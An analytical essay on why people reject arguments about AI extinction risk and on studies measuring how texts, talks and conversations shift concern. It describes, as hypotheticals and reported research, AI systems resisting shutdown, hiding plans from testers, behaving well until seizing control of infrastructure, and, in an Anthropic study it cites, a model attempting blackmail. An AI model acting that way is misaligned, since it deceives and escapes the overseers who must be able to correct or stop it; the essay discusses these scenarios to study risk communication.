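Several writers have proposed causes that people who reject the argument might not notice in themselves. The best known within the AI safety community is inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already believes and the speaker's conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) that people badly underestimate this distance because of how humans evolved. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people and had no writing, so members of a band shared nearly all their background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to explain where it was, but never what an oasis was. A person who made a claim with no obvious support was probably a liar or a fool, and Yudkowsky thinks listeners still react to such claims as if that were true.

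His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist, who has learned from the history of science why simplicity matters so much, will find this a strong argument. Other people will find it mildly interesting, and may decide that the biologist is too attached to the theory. To persuade them, the biologist would at least have to explain first why simplicity matters.

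Advocates of AI safety make the same mistake when they tell someone that an AI with almost any aim would resist being switched off. This claim won't yet make sense to a listener who thinks that programs do what programmers wrote. One participant who rejected the argument in the Rethink Priorities study admitted to not fully understanding AI and asked why nobody could just shut off the computer it was running on.

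Yudkowsky reported no experiment, and his account of ancestral life is hard to test. Good evidence supports part of his claim, that speakers overestimate how much they get across. In a 1990 experiment at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton had people tap out the rhythms of well-known songs on a table. The tappers expected listeners to recognise half the songs, but the listeners recognised 2.5%. The experiment doesn't show that listeners take an unexplained claim as a sign of madness.

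Evidence from AI experts is mixed on whether people reject the argument because they don't know its concepts. Field found that 15% of experts who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But 63% of the experts knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the idea that different aims lead to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Even so, 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so people can evidently accept that step without having read the literature on it.

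A speaker can also blame inferential distance for any failure to persuade, even when the speaker is wrong. An astrologer could attribute listeners' disbelief to missing steps as easily as a biologist could. To use the idea honestly, a speaker has to name the missing step, supply it, and then see whether the listener becomes more convinced.

### Death, growth and everyday life

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) blame three features of human psychology for the public's weak response to extinction warnings. They argue for talking about jobs and children instead. They wrote for the Seismic Foundation and other organisations that want to mobilise people over AI.

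The argument for AI risk starts with death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world. On this account, a slogan such as "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gets people's attention but then makes them reject the message.

In the theory's standard experiment, some people write about their own death and others write about something dull, such as watching television. In a well-known 1994 study, Americans who had written about death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Many Labs 4, a replication project published in 2022, repeated this in 17 laboratories with 1,550 people and could not reproduce the effect, even where the original researchers had advised on the procedure.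 Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had tested fewer people than planned, and that the effect appeared in part of the data. A separate reanalysis tried many rules for which data to include, and its results still counted against the effect. Two experiments by the Norwegian psychologists Sætrevik and Sjåstad also failed to find it.

The refusers' comments also count against this explanation. More than a third of them turned the CAIS statement down because they thought something else was more important, and they very often named nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. One wrote that the environment would make us extinct long before AI could. People who could not bear to think about death would be unlikely to bring up these threats.

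Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people underestimate exponential growth, even when they are well educated and know about the bias. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After four years it will have doubled eight times, to 256 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Someone who expects the length to grow by an hour every six months would forecast nine hours. They would find a scenario of very fast progress unbelievable, and might think there was plenty of time to prepare.

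This bias could account for some of the 21.6% who said "not yet". But the experiments on it test whether people can work out where exponential growth leads, and many sceptics of AI risk doubt that the growth will continue. One expert in Field's survey complained that a reading relied on naively extending a line on a graph, and wrote that the same method would predict transistors smaller than the smallest length in physics. The bias also doesn't explain the scepticism of those who expect very capable AI but think people will control it.

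Finally, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They cite internet searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the CAIS statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, something any parent can imagine.

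The psychological research they rely on here is mostly about memory. It shows that people remember information better if they have related it to themselves, which isn't enough to support a law. The search data come from a single episode, and the stories had named victims and grieving families as well as personal relevance. Existential risk did score lowest of the themes in the group's own message test, but the score can't show which of the three barriers was responsible.

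The nuclear war film *The Day After* is an awkward case for Trippenbach and colleagues because it moved people with a story of mass death. They reply that millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War when it came out. That fits their point about personal experience but makes their point about death harder to defend, since people with such memories had more reason than most to look away.

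Some advocates try to supply the missing experience by asking listeners whether they have ever played a game against someone they had no chance of beating. Others doubt this works, because people readily explain away their defeats. Someone who lost a promotion to a cleverer colleague, for example, may remember only that the colleague was a friend of the boss.

### Films, bad answers and distrust of the speaker

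Only 2.9% of the refusers brought up science fiction, though advocates often worry about sounding like it. The share who had it in mind may be higher, since many of those who merely asserted that AI would not cause extinction could have been thinking of a film. Trippenbach and colleagues think films both help and hinder the argument. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* gave people a picture of losing control of machines, but also led them to expect killer robots and a hero.

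Other people judge AI by the worst thing they have seen it do. An advocate who spends time in an online chat group of technically minded friends described how some of them try a model now and then and remember its worst answer out of five for about a year. Suppose a model gets four tasks in five right. The chance of at least one failure in five attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

so two people in three would come away with a bad answer to remember. The advocate had occasionally changed a friend's mind by handing over a coding agent and letting them use it. This is one person's impression of a few friends, but the remark about Siri follows the same pattern. Bad answers are a sound reason not to trust a model with one's taxes. They are a poor guide to what the next model will do.

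The same friends distrusted the people giving the warnings. Some saw AI as a repeat of the cryptocurrency boom, with several of the same investors behind it. Others thought that a company that says its product has a 25% chance of causing human extinction is advertising the product's power. *Seeking feedback on AIS x-risk post for general public*, a draft article for lay readers, answers that experts are giving up income and prestige to warn people and want development to slow down. That is a fair defense of people who have resigned, but it doesn't address distrust of the heads of AI companies, who signed the CAIS statement and kept building AI.

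A reader of the Rethink Priorities study suggested that people ask whether anyone like them is worried, and that too many of the messengers are "nerdy white men". If so, women should be harder to convince than men. David Moss, who wrote the study, replied that in the group's surveys women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and more supportive of regulating it or pausing research. No one had yet tested the same message from different speakers, though he thought such a test would be fairly easy.

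Warnings about AI can also sound like preaching. The speaker says that an unseen power threatens everybody, that time is short, and that the listener must adopt the speaker's worldview before anyone can be saved. Most people have met an evangelist from a religion they don't share, and they know to be kind and change the subject. A Swedish advocate has described friends responding this way. The darker the conversation became, the more sympathy they offered, which annoyed him because they were treating his state of mind as the problem. He admitted that he would probably do the same if a religious friend asked for advice about a sibling bound for hell.

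Nobody seems to have measured how many listeners make this comparison. Climate campaigners also warn of disaster and ask people to change their lives, yet they have persuaded many people, so the resemblance alone can't be enough to make listeners reject an argument.

### One scenario, told two ways

These explanations predict particular trouble for extinction scenarios that depend on nanotechnology, here meaning machines about the size of large molecules. In a typical version, an AI becomes far more intelligent than its makers, secretly designs such machines and has a laboratory produce the first few. They multiply, spread through the air and kill everyone on the same day. A lay listener has to accept at least six unfamiliar ideas:

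1. An AI can improve itself until it is far more intelligent than its makers.
2. It can hide its plans from the people who test it.
3. It can design working molecular machines with hardly any experiments.
4. It can get people to make the first ones without understanding what they are.
5. The machines can copy themselves from ordinary materials.
6. They can spread everywhere before anyone notices.

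michael-dean-k (2025), in *A grim stealth takeoff scenario*, had the same difficulty with a related story of Yudkowsky's, in which drones the size of mosquitoes infect everyone at once. The blogger never found it very believable, and wrote a replacement that opens in an AI laboratory whose staff think they have their new system contained.

Advocates often answer that such details don't matter, because a superintelligence would have many ways to win. Suppose there are ten, each with a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

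1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A listener who hears only one of the ten methods of killing everyone and thinks it unlikely is right about that method, but may wrongly reject the whole argument. However, the ten methods are probably not independent. If people are too scattered across the planet for one method to kill them all, most of the others may fail for the same reason.

One writer's rule of thumb for choosing a better story, the "mom test", is whether the writer's mother, or somebody like her, would believe it. The test rules out biological weapons, boiling oceans and an AI that can talk anyone into anything. It also discourages killer robots, though the writer calls this the weakest rule. In general, the more conventional the AI's methods, the better. A sympathetic reader added that the story should start with human greed and fear, because nobody finds those hard to believe in.

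Rewritten this way, the scenario might begin with companies letting AI run factories, power stations and deliveries because it costs less than staff and their competitors are doing it too. Armies let it run their weapons because they fear a rival will do so first. The systems work well for years, then start doing things nobody asked for. When officials try to shut them down, they find that AI controls the power, the food supply and the army, and won't give them back.

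The listener now has to accept only two unfamiliar ideas, that an AI can have aims nobody gave it and that it can behave well until it no longer needs to. The rest of the argument is about competition and carelessness, which are already familiar.

The new version has drawbacks, though. It is set in a world much more automated than ours, so listeners can reply that AI is not a threat yet. It gives people years to notice and step in. It also stops at loss of control. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI that killed everyone would need something to do the physical work people do now, and without nanotechnology, one of the few options is a world with a robot in every home. An advocate who avoids both robots and nanotechnology may therefore struggle to explain how the story could end in extinction.

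Critics of the test also thought it was a mistake to leave out biological weapons, which are a real vulnerability and have precedents. One had talked to British civil servants in 2023 and found they took the threat seriously. The test's inventor replied that a mother who hears about engineered viruses as well as AI has two things she doesn't understand.

No one has tested the two kinds of story on randomly chosen listeners. The closest evidence is one account by a newcomer to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. This person looked up AI risk, found a thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips and predictions of a sudden explosion in machine intelligence, and thought it all too silly to consider. They later took the danger seriously after reading a blog post that relied only on the speed, memory and planning ability of computers.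 Those three premises are easy to accept for anyone who has lost to a chess program. But the blog post may have been more persuasive partly because the idea was no longer new to the reader.

If an advocate thinks nanotechnology is the most likely danger but tells the story about factories because listeners accept it more readily, they should at least be honest that the story is an illustration.

### When refusal is reasonable

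Most of these explanations presuppose that the argument is sound and that the fault lies with the listener. But some listeners may have rejected it because it has gaps.

In 2023, a professional forecaster of financial prices who had read a good deal about AI risk explained why he was only partly convinced. He accepted that AI would probably become much more intelligent than people, that intelligence would not make it kind, and that a system on the internet could do plenty of damage. But he asked how anyone could be more than 90% sure that a trained system's aims are deadly when nobody can see what they are. He also thought that advocates expect too much of intelligence. If the venom of a rare Alaskan toad cured cancer and nobody had ever analysed it, a superintelligence that had read every paper on cancer would still need time to obtain the toads and run trials.

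The point about the toad counts more against a sudden takeover than a slow one. He also wrote that even a 5% chance would probably make AI the largest extinction risk of the next five years, and he already wanted governments to take the subject extremely seriously. A campaigner who insisted on 90% would still have lost his support.

Professional critics raise similar problems. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is no standard argument to respond to, no single text that the AI safety community agrees on, and a lack of empirical evidence. They have a stake, since they run Mechanize, an AI company that critics accuse of helping to destroy the world. But a lay listener who has heard three advocates give three different reasons could also fairly complain that there is no standard argument.

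Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* objects that public warnings leave people with "a generic sense of alarm" because they describe no specific route to extinction. But if advocates describe one, many listeners will find it far-fetched. A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, tried to address this problem by examining possible routes. Writing in Scientific American, the researcher starts from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all, and asks what it would take to prove that wrong.

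Many experts give the same reasons as the lay refusers. In Field's survey, 42% of the experts agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, 43% that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. These figures are higher than the Rethink Priorities shares partly because Field gave people the statements to rate. The computer scientist Andrew Ng responded to the CAIS statement in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to readers of an AI newsletter. He wrote that he didn't get it, although scientists he respected had signed. At the Harvard talk, some of the experts left less worried than they had arrived.

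A listener can even be right to reject the argument without having found a flaw in it. Most people have heard clever arguments for things that turned out to be false, and know they can't always spot the error. If only five in every hundred startling arguments they fail to refute are correct, someone who believed all hundred would be wrong 95 times. Some writers call the habit of ignoring such arguments "epistemic learned helplessness", and one of them concluded that most people are right to reject AI risk whatever an advocate tells them. A philosophy professor who discussed AI risk at length with an advocate took it somewhat seriously, but saw it as one more of the strange things that students and colleagues were always trying to convince him of.

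If only five in a hundred startling arguments are correct, a listener has good reason not to give the conclusion a high probability after one conversation, but only weak reason to give it zero. People buy insurance against chances smaller than five percent. A listener who can't judge the argument can also ask what specialists think, and specialists are divided.

If lay listeners often have good reason to turn the argument down, rewording it will help advocates less. Advocates would need better evidence, such as tests of whether AI systems resist control, and would have to tell people about the results that went against their case.

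### The report that people already agree

Some advocates say that lay resistance to the argument is imaginary. One essayist had long avoided the subject with non-technical friends after many exhausting arguments with AI enthusiasts online. When he finally raised it, his friends agreed at once and even finished some of his arguments for him. He wrote in 2023 that every AI safety enthusiast he knew who had tried this had the same experience. He thought people had left *The Terminator* believing that something like it would probably happen one day, and that ChatGPT had made it feel real.

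The polls partly support him. In Rethink Priorities' earlier survey, only 26% of Americans disagreed with the CAIS statement, and in a later one only 13% said there was no chance of extinction from AI. The median estimate of that chance was 15%, higher than the median AI researcher's. Trippenbach and colleagues, who think warnings of extinction don't work, report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

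His friends' agreement is weaker evidence, because people like to agree with a friend who is plainly worried, and agreeing over dinner commits them to nothing. Wilson, whose friends and family mostly thought of science fiction, got the opposite result from what sounds like the same experiment, and neither he nor Wilson counted the responses.

The essayist thought his friends' belief was shallow, and compared them to Christians who believe in hell and go on sinning. Wilson noticed something similar in the 2023 polling. About 22% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. He expected at least as many to worry about it a lot, but fewer did. People like that would agree with every step of the argument over dinner and then, like Ruth the pharmacy manager, put AI eighth on the list, well below the rent.

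## What one argument, article or lecture does

Agreement from friends is poor evidence that an argument persuades, so several researchers have measured how a single text or talk affects people who mostly don't know the advocate. In 2024 AI Impacts ran four online polls with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or leave it "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

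In the main round, 65% of people gave the same answer twice, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The starting estimates averaged 24%, and the ten texts about danger raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points.

A change this small could be luck. The percentages work out to about 100 people who raised their estimates and 75 who lowered them. If all 175 had tossed a coin to pick a direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Some of the movement had little to do with the texts. People who answered on a slider moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. One participant rated a text 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

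### The text about music

The eleventh text, the control, was an argument about music, and readers rated it the third most compelling. They may have judged it carefully, since it could be a good argument about music, but a high rating for one of the other ten texts might then mean as little as the control's.

The control also weakens the finding about probabilities. Two of the genuine arguments raised readers' estimates less than the text about music did. The 1.3 points are the average rise among people who read a genuine argument. To isolate the arguments' effect, AI Impacts would have to subtract the change among the music readers, but there were only about 45 of them, too few to measure a change of a point or two.

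The small number of readers also makes the ranking of the texts unreliable. If all eleven were equally persuasive, each moving 20% of its readers up and 15% down, the net share moved up would still typically differ by about 28 percentage points between the best and worst texts by chance, with 45 readers per text. The texts that did best were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people with bad aims using powerful tools. Texts about AI as a new kind of agent ranked lower. That fits the advice to start a story with greed and carelessness, but the ranking is too noisy to confirm it.

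The appeal to expert opinion came last, although advocates use it constantly and the CAIS statement depends on it. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while the median participant had started at 11%. A reader of the results suggested that the appeal may have come last because it persuaded participants to trust the experts and therefore lower their own estimates.

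Noah Wilson's pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach* gives a different ranking. Wilson showed each of 100 people one of four texts and asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic AI risk. The text on expert opinion came second, behind a story about people gradually losing control. But with only 25 readers per text, the differences between the four could be due to chance.

Wilson's overall result looks far better than that of AI Impacts, since 79% of his readers said they were more concerned. But he didn't ask how concerned they were beforehand, and he offered three ways to answer "more concerned" and only one to answer "less". AI Impacts asked for a probability twice, and only 20% of people gave a higher one the second time. People can sincerely report that a text affected them and still give the same probability as before.

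### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who had collected objections from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

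Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and matched both sets of answers for 89 people. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54. Chance alone would almost never produce a split of 29 to 6, but the split doesn't show whether the cause was the argument, the speaker's manner or the mood in the hall.

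The people who had heard least about the subject moved most.

| Exposure before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.)

The pattern in the table is plausible, because newcomers had more to learn. But Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event. People whose minds had just changed might underestimate how much they had known beforehand, while people who were unmoved might overestimate it. Either error would help create the pattern. The talk did not work only on beginners, since 19 of the 29 people who moved up already knew at least a moderate amount.

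No self-described expert moved up, but there were only ten of them and eight didn't move at all. Field had run a similar test with 111 AI experts, randomly assigning each of them one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the textbook author Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. The experts rated nine statements before and after, and Field found no significant effect from any of the readings. He thinks they may have been defending settled views of what AI is. They may also have seen the arguments before. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a small or moderate effect.

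Kestin and Soares also asked people how confident they were in their estimates. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among those who had known only a little beforehand. They take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But an hour with a fluent speaker can make listeners more confident whether or not the speaker is right.

### How far the Harvard result can be trusted

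The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though only the audience was told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". About 93% of the audience already agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Agreement had little room to rise and ended at 96%, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

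People chose one of seven wide ranges, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range. Someone who went from 59% to 61% therefore counts as having moved 20 points, from 50% to 70%, while someone who went from 41% to 59% counts as not having moved. The median could also jump from 50% to 70% when the mean rose by only about 6 points, because the middle answer in the group had crossed into the next range.

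The study also had no control group, such as the audience for a talk on a different science book, so we can't tell how much of the 6.4-point change the talk caused.

The two speakers also ran the survey, and Soares leads an organisation that exists partly to persuade people on this issue. They published the exact questions and listed most of these weaknesses themselves. Still, a survey by an outside team would be stronger evidence, especially if it covered several events with different speakers.

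### Objections with and without answers

In the first AI Impacts poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments and no replies. Of the 40 people who saw a version like this, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. The Harvard audience also heard objections, for around half an hour, but their estimates still rose.

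One likely reason is that Soares answered the objections. Listeners who hear an objection followed by an answer learn that the speaker has thought about it, and may remember the answer better than the objection, whereas a reader who finishes on an objection can't tell whether anyone has a reply. A reader of the AI Impacts results proposed adding a response after each counterargument, hoping to cancel the effect of merely seeing that a counterargument existed.

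The two settings differed in other ways. The people at Harvard had come to hear Soares, while AI Impacts was paying strangers to read a few paragraphs. Soares also had far more time and spoke in person. The answers to objections don't seem to have persuaded the experts in the audience. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have taken the objections, including the one about language models learning human values from human writing, more seriously than the other listeners did.

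The drop in readers' estimates on paper was justified if the counterarguments were good. The rounds without counterarguments show what happens when people hear only one side, but in a public campaign they would soon hear the other side too.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly giving people an argument alone, with counterarguments, or with counterarguments and replies. If the effects of the first two versions differed by as much as the AI Impacts rounds did, about 45 readers of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real difference is probably smaller, because AI Impacts compared separate rounds and noticed the pattern only afterwards. Even with several hundred readers per version, the test would cost less than a minor advertising campaign.

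### Frightening and hopeful articles

Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if bad actors used it or people lost control of it. One article focused on the danger, another focused on promising ways to reduce it, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

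The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most, followed by the mixed one. Of the people who read the frightening article, 9% called the risk of extinction extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to call it extremely low. The frightening article also increased support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development the most.

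All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, although the differences between the three could have been due to chance. Readers found the hopeful article more credible than the frightening one and were more convinced that regulation would work. People who think a danger is enormous and unstoppable have little reason to want an agency. The frightening and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say that they would look up the subject or start a conversation about it within six months, but nobody checked whether they did.

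There was only one article of each kind, so a better example or a clearer paragraph, rather than the tone, could have made the difference. Johanna also concluded that fear was the main reason the frightening article worked, because readers who felt more afraid gave higher estimates of the risk. But the experiment controlled which article people read, not how afraid they felt, and people who already thought AI was dangerous would have been more likely to feel afraid. Johanna called the work "highly imperfect" and warned that it had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The most reliable result is the basic one, that an article about AI risk raises concern above that of a control group.

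Even headlines can have an effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, with the opening lines of each article, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper, so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in style.

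The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi concede that people asked what AI is capable of causing may mix up how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be.

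The experiments mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, and found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had seen the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That difference just missed significance after correction, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. People rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had seen. Participants saw only five headlines, so the result is weak evidence about how years of coverage might affect the attention of newspapers or governments.

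### Seven pages of warnings

Hou and colleagues gave people much more to read. Their "Doomsday" packet was seven or eight pages drawn from three sources: an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, a newspaper report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic study in which an AI model tried to blackmail an executive over an affair. No participants had a background in computer science, and the analysis included only those who passed a reading test, 97 of whom had read this packet.

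After reading the packet, people's rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale. Their confidence that testing can make AI safe fell from 2.17 to 1.85. They did not change their minds about whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other workers, so the packet hadn't turned them against everything to do with AI.

The questions about loss of control changed between the two surveys, which may explain why average agreement that people might lose control of AI fell from 3.21 to 3.07 after participants read about rogue AI. The first survey used mild statements, for example that AI systems can influence opinions. The second used much stronger ones, for example that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off.

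Other participants had read neutral packets and answered the same questions. Hou and colleagues didn't use them as a control group for the warnings, but the averages they published make it possible. Among readers of the neutral packets on language models, agreement fell by about 0.35, so the estimated effect of the warnings is

(−0.14) − (−0.35) = 0.21 points.

The effect is nearly 0.6 when measured against readers of the neutral packets, which were about systems that recommend films and products. The warnings probably made people more worried about losing control, although the smaller of these gaps is not much larger than chance could produce. The same comparison increases the estimated effect on people's view of AI's impact. Readers of the neutral packets came to see it slightly more favourably, by about 0.1 points, so the warnings lowered people's view by about 0.5 points, rather than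 the 0.4 estimated without a control group.

### What counts as a conversion

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity, asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, before and after they read an article or watch a video. It counts people as converted if AI is only on their second list or has moved up from the first. It counts them as unchanged even if AI has moved down or dropped off.

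The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes ten surveys, each of 50 people, in the United States and the Netherlands. Between 26% and 64% of people converted, depending on the item they saw, with an average of 40%. The average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos did better than articles.

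The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items (*AI X-risk in the News*). An article in The Economist converted 52% of the participants who read it, while two items from Fox News converted around 30%. The group suggests that trust explains the gap, since more than 80% of people had some trust in The Economist and fewer than 60%, on average, had any in Fox. But each rate comes from 50 people, so The Economist's lead over three other items at 48% amounts to two people. Trust in the outlet also can't explain why Yudkowsky's article in Time raised the average probability by 11 points and another Time article raised it by only about 4.

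An apparent conversion may also be little more than a reminder, since anyone who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity will have AI in mind when asked what might wipe out humanity. When Rethink Priorities put nearly the same question to British adults in 2024, about 9% named AI. In an earlier YouGov poll that offered AI on a list of possible causes, 17% picked it. The polls differed in other ways, but many people seem likely to choose AI once somebody mentions it. Rethink Priorities suggests that some find the idea plausible only when prompted, and that others have already thought of it but worry about looking silly.

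A conversion also doesn't measure how likely the person thinks extinction is. Someone who believes nothing will wipe out humanity still has to fill in three blanks, and may put AI third, below nuclear war and an asteroid.

The old rates are a poor guide to how many people the same videos would convert now. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share of Americans who name AI without prompting rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in 2026. People who already put AI at the top of their list can't be counted as converts, however much a video affects them.

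### The designs side by side

| Study | People | What they read or heard | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Effective AI Outreach* | 100 | One short text | Nothing | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first study | 500 | One article or video | Their own earlier answers | Average probability up 6.8 points; 40% "converted" |
| Existential Risk Observatory, second study | 350 | One article or video | Their own earlier answers | About 30% to 52% "converted" |
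| Kestin and Soares | 89 | An hour-long event | Their own earlier answers | Average probability up 6.4 points |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 | Seven or eight pages of warnings | Their own earlier answers | View of AI's effect on society down 0.4 on a five-point scale |
| AI Impacts, main round | 500 | One short text | Their own earlier answers, with one text about music | Average probability up 1.3 points |
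| Field | 111 experts | One short reading | Their own earlier answers and an ordinary article | No significant change |
| Johanna | 1,200 | One article | A random control group | 9% called the risk extremely high after the frightening article, against 2% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Five headlines | A random group that saw none | Up about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale |

The most impressive result comes from the study with no comparison group. This doesn't show that the other effects would vanish under a better design, because the studies also differ in what people read and who they were. An hour with Soares ought to have a larger effect than five headlines. The two experiments with lay participants and a randomly assigned control group both found that warnings raise concern, so the effect is very probably real. Neither reported the change in average probability, so they can't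 confirm the rises of six or seven points.

None of the nine studies measured whether the change lasted, because all of them collected people's final answers soon after the reading or listening. The Existential Risk Observatory mentioned earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but did not check its own. Experiments on persuasion in conversation suggest faster fading. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time researchers contacted people again, and the effect of talking to a person fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. The Harvard audience's 6.4-point change would shrink to about 3 points if half of it persisted, and to less than 1 if it faded by the same proportion as the effect of talking to an AI.

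Testing whether these effects last would not be hard for most of these studies, because they recruited through Prolific, where researchers can invite the same people back a month later. The Harvard poll was anonymous, so surveying that audience again would be harder. Any follow-up would need a control group even more than the original studies did, because participants would keep reading the news, which could also change their views. The share of Americans who name AI as a likely cause of extinction rose by ten points between December 2025 and the Observatory's latest survey in 2026.

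## Conversations with one person, in person and by chatbot

In a conversation, an advocate can ask which step of the argument the listener doubts, while the writer of an article has to guess. Mikhail Samin built his method around this. In *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat*, he tells advocates to assume that the listener is intelligent but lacks some fact, or hasn't yet drawn a conclusion from the facts they have, and to find that gap and fill it.

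The listener's questions usually show where the gap in their understanding is. Some people don't know that many scientists are worried, and Samin is happy to start there, as long as the listener becomes curious about the scientists' reasons. The speaker then has to keep track of the listener's background and reactions. Samin learned to do this partly through "circling", a group exercise in which people sit in a ring and talk about how they are affecting one another, and often find that they have guessed wrong. A speaker may need to return to a point that the listener wasn't ready for, but Samin takes a conversation that keeps repeating itself as a sign that the speaker has misjudged what the listener needs and should try another approach.

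When explaining, the speaker should say only what the listener wants to learn. They should answer the question the listener asked, even if they have a better answer to a similar one.

Samin also insists that speakers never argue beyond what they believe. If a perfect reply comes to mind, they should check that it is true before saying it, and they should take back anything they said that wasn't quite right. Someone who doesn't understand machine learning and is worried because Geoffrey Hinton is worried should say so. His reasons are partly tactical. Opponents have more money to spend on misleading arguments, so he thinks advocates can win only by having the truth on their side.

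A weakness of the method is that it treats disagreement as missing information. Samin tells speakers to consider whether they are wrong about the listener or about which words to use, but not whether they are wrong about AI. A speaker who followed him closely might keep looking for a gap in the listener's knowledge when the listener has a good objection.

### Where other guides differ

The Center for AI Safety and ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* also advise people to listen first, avoid jargon and admit what they don't know. They differ from Samin most over how to handle an objection. ControlAI recommends "bridging", which means acknowledging the other person's point and then steering back to a core message. For example, it suggests telling someone who doubts that the risk is real that the heads of AI companies are themselves concerned. Bridging suits a television interview,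 where a speaker may get one chance to deliver a message, but a friend will probably notice that the speaker hasn't answered the question.

The two organisations also recommend a gentler start. The Center for AI Safety begins with shared values, such as not wanting cars to blow up, and uses people's existing worries to introduce the subject. It suggests that the underlying fear of someone worried about unemployment may be losing control over their own life, which is close to the fear of humanity losing control. That could be a good opening, but someone worried about paying the rent could also hear it as a change of subject.

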